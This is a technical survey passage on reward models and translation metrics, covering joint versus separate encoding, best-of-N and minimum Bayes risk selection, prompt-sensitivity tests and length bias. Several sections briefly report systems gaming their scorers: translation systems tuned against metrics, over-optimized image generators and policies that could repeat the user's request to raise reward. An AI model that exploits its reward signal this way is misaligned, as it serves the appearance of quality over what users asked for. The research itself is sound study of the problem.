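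COMETKiwi reads the source and translation together and did much worse than COMET-22, but it had no reference. Comparing the two MetricX versions gives a better estimate of the reference's effect. Leaving it out lowered agreement by 0.046 at the system level and 0.015 at the segment level. The gaps between COMET-22 and COMETKiwi are several times larger, so differences in their language models or training must matter too.

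Giving a metric the texts together also doesn't guarantee that it compares them. Lavie and colleagues included a control model that receives only the translation. It reached a segment-level agreement of 0.494, better than COMETKiwi, which also receives the source.

*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes an update to a joint metric that kept its basic design. MetricX-24 used the 13-billion-parameter mT5, and MetricX-25 uses the similarly sized Gemma 3. On ratings from 2024, with references, MetricX-25's segment-level accuracy was 2.3 points higher for English to German, 0.6 for English to Spanish and 3.8 for Japanese to Chinese. System-level results were mixed. The newer language model was the largest change, but the input format and training procedure also changed.

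Gemma 3 is a decoder, but Juraska and colleagues turned it into an encoder. They kept its weights, let every token attend to every other, and averaged the final token vectors before computing the score. Developers who want a bidirectional reward model are therefore not limited to small ones. MetricX-25 also accepts a criterion, given as an input line that names the rating method whose scores it should predict. A model trained on two rating methods was about as accurate on each as models trained on that method alone.

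WMT also provides some evidence on outputs optimized against the scorers. Some developers train translation systems with automatic metrics as rewards or use the metrics to choose among candidate translations. Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level comparison using only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way.

| Metric | All systems | Without likely tuned systems | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
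| COMET-22 (separate) | 0.709 | 0.770 | +0.060 |
| MetricX-25 (joint) | 0.711 | 0.756 | +0.045 |
| MetricX-25-QE (joint) | 0.681 | 0.747 | +0.066 |
| COMETKiwi (joint) | 0.526 | 0.551 | +0.025 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | −0.003 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 | −0.009 |

Both separate and joint neural metrics agreed better with people once the tuned systems were removed. The differences between the metrics don't show which design is easier to exploit, because the number of systems tuned to each one is unknown. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that automatic rankings may favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own outputs.

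Since then, the field has moved further towards joint reading by large language models. WMT (2026) describes a task in which metrics mark each error in a translation as major or minor. The organizers can convert these marks into a score by starting at 100 and subtracting 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues prompt open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to produce scores, error annotations and corrections in one pass. These models ranked translation systems more accurately than traditional neural metrics did. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings of the October 2026 task under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". These models differ from COMET in size, pretraining and output as well as encoding, so their success doesn't show which encoding is better.

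### Comparing every candidate with every other

*Minimum Bayes risk decoding* chooses the candidate that agrees best with all the others. The translation system generates N candidates, and a metric scores each one using the others in turn as if they were references. With u for the metric's score, the expected quality of candidate i is

U(i) = (1/N) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ, x).

The sum usually includes the candidate itself for simplicity. A metric that reads the source, candidate and reference together needs a separate run for each pair of candidates. COMET can encode the source and each candidate just once, then use its small network to compare the stored vectors.

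| Candidates | Runs with a joint metric | Runs with separate encoding | Small comparisons with separate encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 17 | 256 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 101 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001 | 1,000,000 |

The candidates are all new, but each vector is used in many comparisons, unlike in ordinary reward scoring, so encoding the candidates separately saves a lot of computation.

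With many candidates, even the small comparisons take time. *Centroid-Based Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) groups similar sentence vectors and compares each candidate only with the centre of each group. With 1,000 candidates and 64 groups, this would need 64,000 comparisons instead of a million. In the paper's translation tests, the method made the comparison step 5.7 times faster, excluding encoding time, and raised the COMET score by up to 0.5%. The method also used COMET to choose the translations, so the higher score isn't independent evidence of better quality. It works only with metrics that encode each sentence independently.

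*Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation* (2024) goes further by combining the references, so that the number of comparisons grows in proportion to N. If the metric were a plain dot product, averaging the reference vectors would change nothing, because

(1/N) Σⱼ hᵢ · hⱼ = hᵢ · h̄,

where h̄ is the average of all the candidates' vectors. COMET's network is not linear in the reference vector, so for COMET this shortcut is only an approximation.

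A developer could use the same idea to choose among a chat assistant's responses. A model could encode each response jointly with the prompt, where joint encoding matters most, and then compare the resulting vectors. But this would select the most typical response. If 12 of 16 summaries of a rental contract give the same wrong notice period, their agreement would favour the mistake.

### SimCLS ranks summaries by similarity

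*SimCLS* (Liu and Liu, 2021) is an early example of separate encoding in what is now called best-of-N. A summarization model writes several candidate summaries of an article. A second model encodes the article and each candidate separately, and the system keeps the candidate whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the article's.

To train the scorer, Liu and Liu sort the candidates by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human summary. The main part of the loss is

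Σ max(0, sⱼ − sᵢ + (j − i)λ), summed over all pairs with i < j,

where sᵢ is the similarity score of the candidate in place i and λ is a small constant. The best candidate therefore has to lead the fourth by three times as much as it leads the second. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss stops rewarding a larger lead once the required margin is reached.

On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, SimCLS raised ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, by 2.51 points over the summarization model BART and by 2.50 over PEGASUS, another summarization model. This shows that separately encoded vectors can distinguish better from worse outputs of a single generator. But the baselines used no reranking, so the comparison doesn't measure what a joint scorer would add. SimCLS was also trained on summaries ranked by ROUGE and then evaluated with ROUGE, which is an easier task than predicting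 human preferences.

Similarity to the article is a reasonable guide to whether a summary covers the main points, but it is less suited to checking details. A contract summary that gives the notice period as one month instead of three may have nearly the same vector as a correct one. A joint scorer can compare the notice period in the summary directly with the one in the contract, though training on ROUGE would do little to teach it this, since changing one word hardly affects the overlap.

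SimCLS also encodes the article only once for all its summaries, but a joint decoder with prompt caching would do the same.

### Image rewards changed more than their encoding

Image generators also have reward models, trained on people's choices between images made from the same prompt. PickScore and HPSv2 start from CLIP, a bi-encoder trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Both score a prompt and an image by comparing their vectors. ImageReward starts from BLIP, an image-and-text model whose text tokens can attend to parts of the image. The newer HPSv3 uses a vision-language model, which processes the image and the prompt in one network.

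In principle, ImageReward and HPSv3 should have an advantage on prompts that combine several objects and properties, such as "a red cube on top of a blue ball". They can use the prompt to locate the cube in the image and check its colour and position, while a CLIP-based scorer has to encode all such details in the image's vector before the vector is compared with the prompt.

Published preference accuracies don't isolate this advantage. PickScore is more accurate than ImageReward on the data collected for PickScore, but less accurate on the data collected for ImageReward. The two collections differ in their prompts, image generators and annotators, and the scorers start from different pretrained models. Training on data similar to the test data can easily affect a scorer's accuracy more than a difference in encoding does.

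HPSv3 changed even more at once. According to *HPSv3* (2025), earlier scorers suffered from limited data, poor feature extraction and inefficient loss functions. HPSv3's dataset contains 1.17 million comparisons, covering outputs of recent generators and real photographs of varying quality. The scorer also uses a vision-language model instead of the usual backbone, trained with a ranking loss that accounts for uncertainty. A gain over HPSv2 could come from any of these changes.

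The closest comparison on images is still between the Qwen team's image-and-text reranker and bi-encoder. Joint encoding mostly did better, but the task was to find relevant material, not to choose the better of two images made from the same prompt.

Developers have trained image generators against both separate and joint scorers. With many generators, the gradient of the reward can pass through the image back into the generator, which allows more direct training than is usual with text. The ImageReward paper tuned a generator this way and found that people preferred its images to the original's. Other developers have tuned generators on PickScore and HPSv2, and in some cases the images became less varied when the developers optimized too far. These experiments used different generators, training methods and amounts of optimization, so they don't show whether joint scorers are better training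 targets.

*HPSv3* also describes a way to use the reward without training the generator. The system refines an image over several rounds and keeps the candidate with the highest HPSv3 score in each. The developers report that this repeated best-of-N improves image quality without additional data. A fair test of the encoding would run the same procedure with a CLIP-based scorer trained on the same 1.17 million comparisons and have people judge the final images.

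### One response, many users

People disagree about what makes a response good, so some developers train reward models for individual users. *LoRe* (2025) describes a method based on *low-rank* rewards, in which every user's reward is a weighted combination of a few shared ones. In symbols,

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y),

where φ(x, y) is a short vector that a language model computes from the prompt and response together, and w_u lists the weights for user u. The prompt and response are encoded jointly, and only the user is separate.

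Suppose φ has two entries, one for brevity and one for thoroughness. A short contract summary has the vector (0.9, 0.3) and a detailed one has (0.2, 0.8). For a user with weights (0.8, 0.2), the summaries score 0.78 and 0.32. For a user with weights (0.2, 0.8), they score 0.42 and 0.68. The first user therefore prefers the short summary and the second prefers the detailed one, although the language model has encoded each summary only once. In practice the entries are learned and need not have such clear meanings.

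This saves computation in the same way as encoding written criteria separately. It does so even for a policy's new responses, because the system can score each one for many users.

New users are also easy to add. With φ fixed, the Bradley-Terry probability that user u prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is

σ(w_u · [φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)]).

This is logistic regression with one unknown weight for each entry of φ. If φ has ten entries, the developer estimates ten numbers from the new user's choices instead of adjusting billions of parameters.

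The small number of weights also limits which tastes the model can represent. If a user dislikes rhetorical questions and no combination of the entries in φ reflects whether a text contains them, no choice of weights can capture that dislike. Separate user vectors therefore work best when people's tastes vary along a few common dimensions, and less well for unusual or very specific requests.

*LoRe* reports that its method predicts preferences more accurately than the baselines, adapts better to unseen users, and still performs well as the number of users grows. These results support sharing a few reward dimensions across users. But the experiments compare complete personalization methods, so they don't show how much accuracy would change if the same language model read each user's description or past choices together with the response. *LoRe* leaves online RLHF to future work, and its accuracy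 on existing responses doesn't show whether the user weights would stay reliable for a policy trained to raise the scores.

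## Whether joint reward models use the prompt

A joint reward model can compare every part of a response with the prompt, but its design does not force it to. If it scored the response alone, it would be no better than the one-dimensional bi-encoder that gives every prompt the vector f(x) = 1. To test whether reward models use the prompt, researchers have deleted or replaced it. Released reward models lower the score of a response that answers an obviously different question, but their preference between two responses can depend very little on what the user asked.

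### Deleting the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested scorers that estimate the probability that a mathematical solution is right. These scorers were trained on right-or-wrong labels, not on preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers sampled 32 solutions per question, changed part of the scorer's input, and measured how much the score changed. Deleting the question generally changed the score less than deleting half of the solution's steps, or everything in the solution except the final answer. Substituting another question changed it more, and putting random numbers into the original question changed it most, especially on school mathematics.

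They also used the altered scores for best-of-N. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. The Skywork scorers chose among 16 solutions from a 7B policy, and the Llama scorers among 8 from a 1B policy.

| Scorer | Policy alone | Best-of-N | Question deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
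| Llama 8B, trained on whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, trained on single steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the Skywork scorers keep 81% and 93% of the gain from best-of-N, and the Llama scorers keep 71% and 77%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the scorers mostly check whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the problem matters less than people assume.

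The last column suggests that the Llama scorers do use the question. A scorer that ignored it would choose equally well with any question attached, but with the wrong one these scorers chose worse solutions than the policy writes on average. A good scorer should also show the large effect of random numbers, because a solution to the old problem is usually wrong for the new one. The deletion result is more likely due to redundancy, since a worked solution tends to repeat the quantities in the question and many arithmetic errors are visible without the question.

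### Wrong prompts and a fixed instruction

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) ran similar tests on reward models for general chat. They rescored each response under four random prompts from the same dataset, three related prompts that asked for something else, and one fixed instruction such as "Please respond."

The six main reward models have 7 to 8 billion parameters. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, a response scored higher with its own prompt than with any of four random ones 88% to 99% of the time, where chance is 20%. A random prompt lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, and a related one by 1.1 to 2.6. For two of the models, part of the drop with related prompts comes from the prompts themselves. When a stock reply replaced every response, it still scored higher with the original prompt than with any of the three related ones 43% and 47% of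 the time, where chance is 25%.

Much of the variation in scores still lay between prompts when the fixed instruction replaced every prompt. On the older HelpSteer dataset, with four responses to each of 378 prompts, 26% of the variation in human ratings lies between prompts and the rest among responses to the same prompt. For the 18 released scorers, the share between prompts is 45% to 65%. With the fixed instruction, it was 47% to 79% for the six main models. This is possible because responses to the same prompt resemble each other. Four poems have more in common than a poem and a piece of code, so a scorer that receives only the responses can still give all the poems similar scores.

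Using the fixed instruction also weakened the relationship between a prompt's average score and its average human rating. The correlation was 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts, but only −0.03 to 0.15 with the fixed instruction, even though the scores still clustered by prompt. For example, if all four answers to a question name the wrong president, a reader can tell that they are all bad only by seeing the question.

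The original correlations are somewhat inflated, because people and models judged the same four responses. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took the model's average from half of the responses and the human average from the other half, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.31. The human averages of the two halves correlate at only 0.38, which is not much higher. Some of the lost agreement may also come from the fixed instruction being an unusual input.

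### A preference that survives the wrong prompt

Best-of-N and most policy training depend on the gap between scores, and a wrong prompt can lower both scores without changing the gap. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took preference pairs from an 8B reward model's training data and replaced their prompts with random ones. The score gaps between preferred and rejected responses stayed centred on their original values.

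This is compatible with the large drops in *Poolwise*. Suppose a careful summary of a rental contract scores 5 and a careless one scores 3. When the prompt is replaced with a question about South Africa's president, they score 2 and 0. Both scores fall because of the mismatch, but the careful summary still scores 2 points higher.

That preference may not be a mistake, since people might also prefer the better-written of two irrelevant texts. Prompts that should reverse the preference are a stricter test. Mao and colleagues built such a dataset from pairs of Reddit replies by adding copies of the pairs with the preference reversed. Each copy's prompt ended by asking for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever favored the originally rejected reply. A model could learn both versions by using the added sentence. They trained a 1B model on the mixture and tested it on RewardBench,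 which measures how often a reward model scores the better response higher. It averaged 46.4%, against 52.0% for a model trained only on the original pairs. The conflicting examples had partly cancelled each other out, even though the added sentence distinguished them. A larger model might have handled that sentence better.

### A term that Bradley-Terry training leaves open

The Bradley-Terry loss also does not determine how much a prompt adds to the scores of all its responses. If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), then c(x) cancels out of every score difference, so the reward models r and r′ have the same loss on every comparison. More comparisons of the same kind cannot distinguish them, because each one is between responses to the same prompt. The function c can also depend on anything that the responses to a prompt have in common, such as being in French.

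Training on numerical ratings does determine this term. Let eⱼ be the score of response j minus its human rating, and ē the average of these errors over the n responses to a prompt. The average squared error is

(1/n) Σⱼ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σⱼ (eⱼ − ē)² + ē².

Adding c(x) to the scores leaves the first term on the right unchanged and turns the second into (ē + c(x))², which is smallest when c(x) = −ē.

Here is a case with two prompts and two responses each. The last column adds 5 to the scores under the second prompt.

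| Prompt | Response | Human rating (0 to 4) | r | r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize this contract | Careful summary | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Summarize this contract | Careless summary | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Who is the president? | Outdated name, with a date | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Who is the president? | Outdated name | 0 | −2 | 3 |

The gaps are 1 and 2 in both columns, so both models have losses of 0.31 and 0.13. Best-of-2 also selects the careful summary and the dated answer with both models. But suppose a developer keeps the two highest-scoring of the four responses as training data. With r, these are the two summaries, whose average rating is 3.5, while with r′ they are the two answers about the president, whose average rating is 1.

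### Selecting responses across prompts

Developers make this kind of selection when they filter a dataset or accept every response scoring above a single cutoff. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested it by pooling the responses to all prompts, keeping the 30% with the highest scores, and averaging their human ratings.

They trained Qwen3 models on groups of four rated responses to each of 5,239 prompts, using the two-part squared error above. One version used each prompt's correct average rating as the target of the second part. Another used the same averages shuffled among the prompts, and a third omitted the second part. The table shows results on 1,123 new prompts, averaged over five runs. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs of responses to the same prompt that the model ordered correctly.

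| Target for a prompt's average score | 0.6B: rating of kept responses | 0.6B: pair accuracy | 1.7B: rating of kept responses | 1.7B: pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.30 | 73.4% | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| Shuffled | 3.18 | 73.7% | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| None | 3.20 | 74.2% | 3.23 | 76.1% |

A random selection would average 2.85, and a perfect one 3.81. The correct targets gave better selections in every run at both sizes, by about 0.1 points. The models without a target for the average had the highest pair accuracy, so a developer who chose by pair accuracy would have picked a worse model for filtering.

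In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the 1.7B model with Bradley-Terry on 6,667 preference pairs and again tested it on HelpSteer, where random selection averages 2.83. It reached 3.04, while training on ratings with correct averages reached 3.22. The Bradley-Terry model's gain over random selection was therefore only a little over half as large, although the pair accuracies were similar (66.8% and 68.1%). The undetermined term probably isn't the whole reason, because ratings also contain information about how much better one response is than the other.

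In released models, the term c(x) carries useful information even though the loss doesn't determine it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated each prompt's typical score from 12 separately generated responses and subtracted it from the scores under that prompt, which removes c(x) without changing any ranking within a prompt. The average rating of the kept responses fell for all six main models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and by at least 0.15 for the three of them trained only on pairwise preferences. A plausible reason is that a network uses the same weights for every prompt. If it learns to score answers lower for a feature that separates good answers from bad ones on one question, such as a factual error, it also gives low scores to every answer on a question where all the answers are bad. Subtracting the typical score removes this useful difference between prompts along with any arbitrary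 offset.

Better data selection may still make little difference to the fine-tuned model. In a preliminary test, the researchers fine-tuned a 1.7B policy on data filtered with either the original or the adjusted scores and found no difference between the resulting policies.

### Why response features are often enough

Like the one-dimensional bi-encoder, a scorer that never used the prompt could match the best joint scorer on all the training data if every response in that data revealed its prompt. But it would score a fluent answer to the wrong question as if that question had been the prompt. Real responses only partly reveal their prompts, but this partial information may be enough to explain most preferences in a dataset.

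The usual preference data does little to prevent this. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that both responses in a pair are always on topic, so the scorer never has to reject an irrelevant one. If the longer response is preferred in 80% of pairs, a scorer can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. In training data for search rerankers, by contrast, a passage that is right for one query can serve as a wrong passage for others, so the reranker can't identify the right answer from the passage alone.

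Released reward models reject random responses, as *Poolwise* found, but they have more trouble with subtler changes of subject. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model lengthen good responses in two ways, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly from the question while remaining polite and fluent. On general requests for help, an ordinary 9B reward model scored the on-topic version higher exactly half the time, which is chance. The test used only about 100 such requests.

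If a reward model used only the response, the same text would earn the highest reward whatever the user asked. The penalty for drifting from the starting policy would reduce this problem, because that policy rarely answers a question about a contract with a poem. The penalty would protect less against responses that are only slightly off topic, so a tenant who asks how to end a contract early might get a thorough explanation of how to renew it.

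### Training with mismatched prompts

The most direct remedy is to add the missing examples to the training data. Liu and colleagues shuffled responses among prompts and labelled the new pairs by rule. A response written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt, even if people rejected the first and preferred the second in the original comparisons. Two responses written for other prompts count as a tie. Each original example yields 14 new ones, and they kept mainly those that their existing model got wrong. This increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

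The 9B reward model, which takes both responses in one input, improved from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench. Its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat examples but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. With best-of-64, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, and the average response length fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters.

The shorter responses suggest that much of the gain came from removing a bias towards length. In the original data, about 60% of the preferred responses were the longer ones. In the new pairs, a long response that won in its own conversation loses under other prompts, so length no longer predicts the winner. Removing the bias is an improvement, but it doesn't require the model to use the prompt for anything beyond the topic. The ties directly contradict a preference that persists under the wrong prompt, yet leaving them out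 lowered the adjusted win rate of a policy trained on the model's choices only from 52.5% to 51.7%. The new pairs also leave c(x) undetermined, since each still has a single prompt.

Random mismatches between prompt and response are easy to detect, like random wrong passages in search. Pairing a response with a related prompt that asks for something else would give a harder negative, probably closer to the mistakes a competent policy makes.

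### Separating prompt-free from prompt-related reward

Mao and colleagues leave the data unchanged and choose which pairs to train on. They split the score gap between two responses into a *prompt-free* part, g, which is the same for every prompt, and a *prompt-related* part that makes up the rest. They choose g so that the prompt-related part favours neither response on average:

E[σ(Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − g)] = 1/2,

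where Δr is the reward model's score gap and the average runs over prompts that could have led to these two responses. In practice, they sample prompts from the dataset, weight each one by how probable the two responses are under it, and find g by repeatedly halving an interval. This needs no second reward model.

Suppose there are two equally likely prompts, one asking for a detailed summary and the other for a brief one. The reward model scores a long summary 3 points above a short one under the first prompt and 1 point above it under the second. Then g is 2, and the prompt-related parts are +1 and −1. The prompt shifts the scores in the right direction, but the model's general preference for length is larger than the shift, so the long summary still scores higher when the prompt asks for a brief one.

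During training, the researchers update the model on pairs where g is small or favours the rejected response, and postpone the others. When the preferred response was the longer one in 80% of pairs, this method raised a 1B model's RewardBench average from 50.6% to 55.8%. On the Reddit data with reversed preferences, it recovered most of the loss, reaching 51.6%. With 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, it improved an 8B model from 72% to 82%, while Liu and colleagues' method reached 77%. In best-of-32, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 35.8% to 44.7%.

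### Recovering the prompt from the response

Lu and colleagues used how closely a response reflects its prompt as a training signal. They trained a decoder to predict a vector for the prompt from features of the response, using four responses to each of 20,000 prompts. The squared error of this prediction is low when the response closely reflects the prompt. Good responses had a lower error than longer or more flattering rewrites 87.7% of the time. But the error separated preferred from rejected responses no better than chance, so it measures something other than general quality.

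The researchers add the error to the Bradley-Terry loss:

L = −log σ([r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)] + k(s⁺ − s⁻)),

where k sets its weight. If the preferred response has the lower error, s⁺ − s⁻ is negative, and the reward model needs a larger score gap to reach the same loss. In effect, it learns the ordinary reward minus k times the error.

A 9B model trained this way improved from 83.2% to 86.8% on RewardBench, against 85.9% for the researchers' adaptation of *RRM*. With a 2B model, *RRM* did better, scoring 75.5% against 74.5%. In the test with slight drift, the 9B model scored the on-topic version higher 64.2% of the time, up from 50%. In best-of-8, the length-adjusted win rate rose slightly, from 48.3% to 49.9%.

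The method is weakest where a good response should not follow the prompt. A refusal may reveal little about a harmful request, so the added term can favour a response that complies. Lu and colleagues switch the term off for the most extreme pairs, about 7% of the data, but accuracy on safety still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. A response can also match the prompt closely and still be factually wrong. A policy might raise its score by repeating the user's request, much as web publishers insert likely queries into their pages.

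All three groups tested their reward models with best-of-N, on policies trained once from the reward model's choices, or both. None measured whether the reward model kept using the prompt while a policy trained against it over many rounds.

### Document quality in search

Scoring a text partly on its own merits is not always a mistake, and search engines do it deliberately. PageRank, the method on which Sergey Brin and Larry Page founded Google, estimates a web page's importance from the links that other pages make to it, before any query arrives. Probability theory gives a reason to include such a score. By Bayes' rule,

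log P(d | q) = log P(q | d) + log P(d) − log P(q),

where P(d | q) is the probability that document d is the one the user wants, given query q. The first term on the right measures how well the query fits the document, and the second is the document's general quality or popularity. The third is the same for every document, so it can't change the ranking for one query, just like c(x) in a reward model.

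Some prompt-free reward is legitimate for the same reason. Clear and grammatical writing improves a response to almost any prompt. Mao and colleagues aim to drive the prompt-free part towards zero in training, which could remove useful preferences along with the bias towards length.

Search engineers can compute document quality separately, base it on evidence from outside the document, and choose its weight. A reward model outputs one number that combines quality and fit to the prompt, and all the evidence for both comes from text that the policy controls. ODIN, a method that Liu and colleagues compare with theirs, is closer to search practice because it learns separate scores for length and for the rest of quality. A policy trained on ODIN's quality score reached a length-adjusted win rate of 48.3%, compared with 33.5% for an ordinary reward model and 52.5% for *RRM*. But ODIN separates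 only length, and its developers had to identify that feature in advance.

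## Judging candidates one at a time or together

An ordinary reward model encodes each response together with the prompt, but without access to the other responses. Developers train it on comparisons and use it to make comparisons, so it might do better if it processed rival responses together. Search researchers have built rerankers that process passages together, but on ordinary relevance tests these rank little better than a well-trained reranker that takes one passage at a time. Separate scores cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A model can represent such cycles while still encoding each response by itself, but it is unclear how much policies trained with such a model benefit.

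### Two passages at a time

A *pointwise* scorer takes one candidate per call, a *pairwise* scorer takes two, and a *listwise* scorer takes many. Pradeep, Nogueira and Lin (2021), in *The Expando-Mono-Duo Design Pattern for Text Ranking*, describe a pairwise reranker called duoT5. Its input contains the query and passages i and j, and its output is the probability pᵢⱼ that passage i is more relevant. One of the two best formulas for combining these results into a score for each passage is

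sᵢ = Σⱼ [pᵢⱼ + (1 − pⱼᵢ)].

The formula uses both orders of every pair. If the model gives whichever passage comes first a probability of 0.6 even when the two are equally good, the pair adds 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 to each passage's score, so the bias cancels.

duoT5 compares passages in pairs, so fifty passages need 50 × 49 = 2,450 calls. Pradeep and colleagues therefore apply it only to the top results of the pointwise reranker monoT5. With 3-billion-parameter models, this raised MRR@10 on MS MARCO from 40.9 to 42.0. With much smaller models, it raised the score from 38.1 to 39.2, which is below the 39.8 the large monoT5 reaches alone. Most of the benefit came from reordering the first few results.

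The table shows how many calls each method needs to judge 16 responses.

| Method | Responses per call | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 1 | 16 |
| Pairwise, every pair in one order | 2 | 120 |
| Pairwise, every pair in both orders | 2 | 240 |
| Pairwise knockout tournament | 2 | 15 |
| Listwise, up to 20 per call | 16 | 1 |
| Listwise, windows of 4 that move up by 2 | 4 | 7 |

Pairwise calls are also longer because each includes two responses. With a 500-token prompt and 1,000-token responses, the 120 calls process 300,000 tokens without caching, compared with 24,000 for the pointwise model. A knockout tournament takes far fewer calls but identifies only the winner, so it suits best-of-N better than policy training.

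### Many passages in one input

Language models that rerank whole lists usually take about 20 passages at a time and output a ranking of them. *Set-Encoder* (Schlatt, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) describes how such models handle 100 passages. The model first reorders positions 81 to 100, then 71 to 90, and so on up to the top 20, which takes nine calls. Because these windows overlap, a good passage can climb from last place to first in one pass. The passage that starts first appears only in the final window, so it can't fall below twentieth.

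Sixteen responses usually fit into one call, so a group judge like the one in *You Only Judge Once* doesn't need to process them in windows. It may still be sensitive to their order. Schlatt and colleagues gave several listwise models the same passages in different orders. GPT-4o lost much of its accuracy when the best passages came last, and when it received all 100 passages at once, it tended to leave them where they were. RankZephyr's training included measures against this bias, and its accuracy changed only slightly.

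A search engine's first stage supplies a sensible starting order, but a policy's responses come in no meaningful order. Shuffling them prevents any response from systematically benefiting from its position, but turns the position bias into noise in the rewards. Averaging over several shuffles reduces the noise but multiplies the number of calls.

### Interaction without an order

The Set-Encoder avoids the problem by putting each passage in its own input with the query and a special interaction token. Tokens in one input can attend to the interaction tokens of all the others. Position numbering restarts in each input, so the model has no information about the order of the passages. Schlatt and colleagues compared the Set-Encoder with monoELECTRA, which is essentially the same model without the interaction. The table averages results over two years of TREC queries, with candidates from BM25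 and from ColBERT.

| Reranker | Passages per input | nDCG@10 | Time for 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| monoELECTRA, 330 million parameters | 1 | 75.6 | 0.22 s |
| Set-Encoder, 330 million parameters | 1, with interaction | 76.0 | 0.22 s |
| RankZephyr, 7 billion parameters | 20 | 74.7 | 24.0 s |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 75.5 | 18.8 s |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 75.5 | 7.4 s |

The differences between the Set-Encoder and the other models in the table were not statistically significant. Schlatt and colleagues point out that TREC's assessors judged each passage independently, so a model can predict their labels without comparing passages. Interaction between passages did help on a task that requires it, in which a near-duplicate of a higher-ranked passage earns almost no credit. The Set-Encoder scored 81.2 on that task and monoELECTRA scored 76.9, but without earlier training to detect duplicates, the Set-Encoder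 scored 76.1.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ListConRanker*, found a larger benefit. Their model encodes the query and each passage separately, then passes all the vectors through two more transformer layers in which the passages attend to one another. Over four Chinese datasets, its mean average precision (a measure of ranking quality) was 73.3, compared with 71.5 for a version without these layers. Most of the gain came from one dataset with about 1,000 candidates per query, where the system repeatedly discarded the lowest-ranked fifth. When it processed all the candidates at once, it scored lower on that dataset than the version without the extra layers.

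There is less evidence for reward models. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, describes pointwise scoring as the most common pattern. Among the 9B models discussed earlier, an ordinary pointwise model scored slightly higher on RewardBench than the pairwise model that *RRM* started from, but different teams trained them. The explanation for the Set-Encoder's result applies only partly here, because annotators usually compare responses side by side. Still, separate scores can reproduce any set of comparisons that fits a single ranking.

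### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose three tenants rank three summaries of a rental contract from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each tenant is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

No scalar reward can reproduce these majorities, because its score differences around the cycle always add up to zero:

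[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

They can't all be positive. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the three summaries have equal scores, which predicts an even split for every pair. In this example, a personalized model such as the one in *LoRe* would solve the problem without having to represent cycles, because each tenant has an ordinary ranking. Cycles could still arise if one person judged different pairs by different criteria.

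A cycle also makes the summary returned by the knockout tournament depend on the draw. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C, so the system returns C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A, so the system returns A.

### Preference embeddings

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent each response by a vector instead of a single score. The model encodes the prompt and response jointly, as usual, but without the rival responses. In the simplest version, the vectors have two entries, and the score for v against w is

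s(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so the product is called *skew-symmetric*. An ordinary dot product has the same value in both orders, so it can measure how similar two responses are but not which one is preferred. The preference probability is σ(s), so the probabilities for the two orders always add up to 1. With a pairwise judge that takes both responses in one input, they may not.

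If both vectors have length 1, s is the sine of the angle from v to w. The three summaries can therefore lie 120° apart on a circle:

| Summary | Vector | Opponent it beats | Score | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | B | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | C | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | A | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The ordinary reward model is the special case in which every vector is (r, 1), so the product is the difference between the two rewards. Larger models add up several such products, each with a weight that depends on the prompt. If the vectors can have any magnitude, 16 entries per response can represent any pattern of pairwise scores among 16 responses. The model still runs only 16 times, and then 120 small products are computed, one for each pair.

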